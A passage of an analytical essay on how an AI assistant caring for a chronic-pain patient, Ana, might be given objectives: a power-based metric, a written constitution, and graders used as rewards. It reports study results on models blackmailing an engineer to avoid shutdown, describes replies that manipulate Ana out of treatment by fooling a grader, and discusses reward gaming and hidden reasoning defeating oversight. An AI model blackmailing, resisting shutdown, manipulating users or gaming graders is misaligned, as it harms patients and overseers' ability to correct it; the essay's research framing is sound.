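An AI could also reward itself for what Ana is able to do and ignore what she wants. This design doesn't use her verdict, so it avoids the premise that verdicts are unobservable. Earlier work on "empowerment" measured how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next, which is roughly how much control they have over it. Heitzig and Potham argue that this measure is a poor guide to whether people can achieve their goals, and propose one based on a wide range of goals a person might have.

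In their model, a goal is a set of states of the world that someone might want to bring about. For each possible goal $g$, the AI calculates $C_h^g(s)$, which is 1 if person $h$ has already achieved the goal in state $s$. Otherwise, it is the chance that they will achieve it if they try, with later success counting for less. The person's power, in bits, is

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

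Heitzig and Potham derive the form of this equation from a list of desirable properties and suggest $\zeta = 2$. A person who can reach any of $k$ goals with certainty has $\log_2 k$ bits, so each doubling of their options adds one bit. When $\zeta$ is above 1, reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. With $\zeta = 2$, two certain goals give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give 0 bits.

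Suppose Ana might have nine goals, such as working a full day or sleeping through the night. She has already achieved one, and her chance of achieving each of the others depends on the AI's action:

| Option | Chance of achieving each other goal | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| TREAT | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| MASK | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| WAIT | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| RECONCILE | 0.4 | 1.2 |

RECONCILE does worst because the calculation doesn't depend on which of these goals Ana has. Persuading her to want less doesn't help her achieve more. It also does some harm, because once she believes her pain is normal, she won't see a doctor, even if she wants to sleep through the night. This gives the design an advantage over every anchor that relies on her opinion.

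The measure also gives the AI a reason to look after people who have little power. When Heitzig and Potham combine several people's power, they give the most weight to those with the least. With one of their parameters set to 1, if two people have 3 bits of power each and one falls to 2 bits, no gain to the other can make up for the loss. This weighting matters because helping one person can reduce another's power, which is the subject of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025). The weighting would also make it harder for an AI to sacrifice a few easily persuaded patients for a better average.

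The drawback is that the measure counts suffering only as far as it limits what Ana can do. Suppose the AI leaves her pain untreated but gives her a travel pass, a tutor and other help that open up eight new goals, each with an 80% chance of success. Her power rises to about 3.0 bits, slightly more than with TREAT. If her pain doesn't stop her from doing things, relieving it adds only one achievable goal. The measure is therefore the wrong standard for an AI whose main task is to relieve suffering, though it could be a good constraint on one.

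Valuing options can also conflict with a person's choice to give them up. Alice asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. An AI that maximized her power would have some reason to reject that instruction, unless better health gave her more options than the refusals took away. The same conflict arises when someone wants to marry or have a child, since both rule out other ways of living.

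Under this approach, the AI doesn't need to know Ana's goals, but it needs other knowledge that it might also get wrong. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), a closely related paper, defends leaving out people's actual goals because they change and nobody can reliably identify them. The AI still needs a list of possible goals, a model of how people with each goal would behave, and a model of the world. Heitzig and Potham suggest drawing the list from language models, so that nobody would have to collect data about each person's goals. How the list divides goals would affect the result, since splitting one hobby into ten goals would make it count ten times. An AI searching for high scores would also find actions whose benefits exist only in its model. The paper is theoretical and leaves tests of the approach to a companion paper.

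*Who's in Charge?* defines empowerment differently, by whether people see their situation accurately and act on their own values. Losing a skill doesn't make someone less empowered in this sense, as when a person who has GPS can no longer navigate by the stars. By this standard, RECONCILE disempowers Ana even if she can do everything she could before. This seems closer to what most people would find wrong with RECONCILE, but it again requires judging which values are really hers.

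### A standard in words

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave. The document asks Claude to give weight to people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Under it, reliance on Claude is acceptable if it is the kind "that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about their having other sources of support.

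Joe Carlsmith, one of the constitution's two lead authors, had earlier questioned whether idealized judgement could determine what people should value. The constitution treats idealized judgement as only one consideration among several. Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to draw on what people have long known about being good for one another: that flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation do harm, and that moralizing is disrespectful. This gives Claude some guidance when it can't tell what a particular person would endorse.

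The constitution would count against RECONCILE, which depends on telling Ana something false. It also rejects the idea that doing nothing is automatically safe, so it would count against WAIT too. The hardest case is one where someone else has already persuaded Ana. Claude is supposed to respect people's decisions about their own lives, so if she asked it to stop mentioning treatment, it could express concern but would probably have to comply.

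The original argument depends on the premise that there must be a number for the AI to maximize. With a written standard there may not be one, depending on how the AI is trained. If a model learns from documents about the constitution, or from examples of good replies, it is imitating text and earns no reward. But developers also use reinforcement learning, which needs a reward. If another model grades each reply by estimating whether Ana would endorse it on reflection, the grade is an estimate of her verdict, and the original argument applies again.

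Using a grader to select training examples is less risky than using its grades as rewards. Suppose one in 100 of a model's replies talks Ana out of treatment so gracefully that the grader wrongly approves it. If the developers train the model only on approved replies, about 1% of the examples will be bad, and the model will learn to write such replies about 1% of the time. If they instead use the grades as rewards, and the bad replies score 9 while honest ones score 8, training will make the bad replies steadily more common. Showing the grader a simulated outcome, as in the hindsight experiments, would help mainly against false promises.

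Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how well different kinds of alignment training carry over to new situations in *Teaching Claude Why*. They gave models fictional dilemmas in which the model could achieve its goal unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training a model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas, with replies that a language model had judged well behaved, reduced its misbehavior rate only from 22% to 15%. Selecting replies with a preference model worked even worse, probably because that model judged such situations poorly.

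Replies that explained the ethical reasons for behaving well reduced the rate to about 3%. The most efficient training data consisted of conversations in which the user, rather than the model, faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice. Training on this data worked as well as direct training on about 28 times as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a separate, broader audit. Much of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each reply to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

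In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Improvements from this kind of training also persisted through later reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that the written standard matters. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended behavior they were trained on first.

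These are good results for training on reasons, but they come from tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes. An AI could refuse to do all of these things and still tell Ana what she wants to hear. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to game its reward when training encourages it. They say developers still have to work out how to make rewards consistent with the constitution.

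Later evidence from the same company is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. In the earlier experiments, too, training directly on one kind of test did little for behavior elsewhere. The update suggests that, despite the successes of May 2026, the general problem was still unsolved in December. For example, a model might learn to avoid encouraging dependence in conversations about loneliness but still encourage it in conversations about chronic pain.

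Graders may also have less evidence to judge by as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. A grader that reads a kind, sensible message to Ana can't tell whether the model was trying to help her or had learned that such messages score well. Lindsey's team is working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly, which might reveal the difference. But if developers rewarded models for passing such an inspection, it would become another proxy that a model could learn to satisfy.
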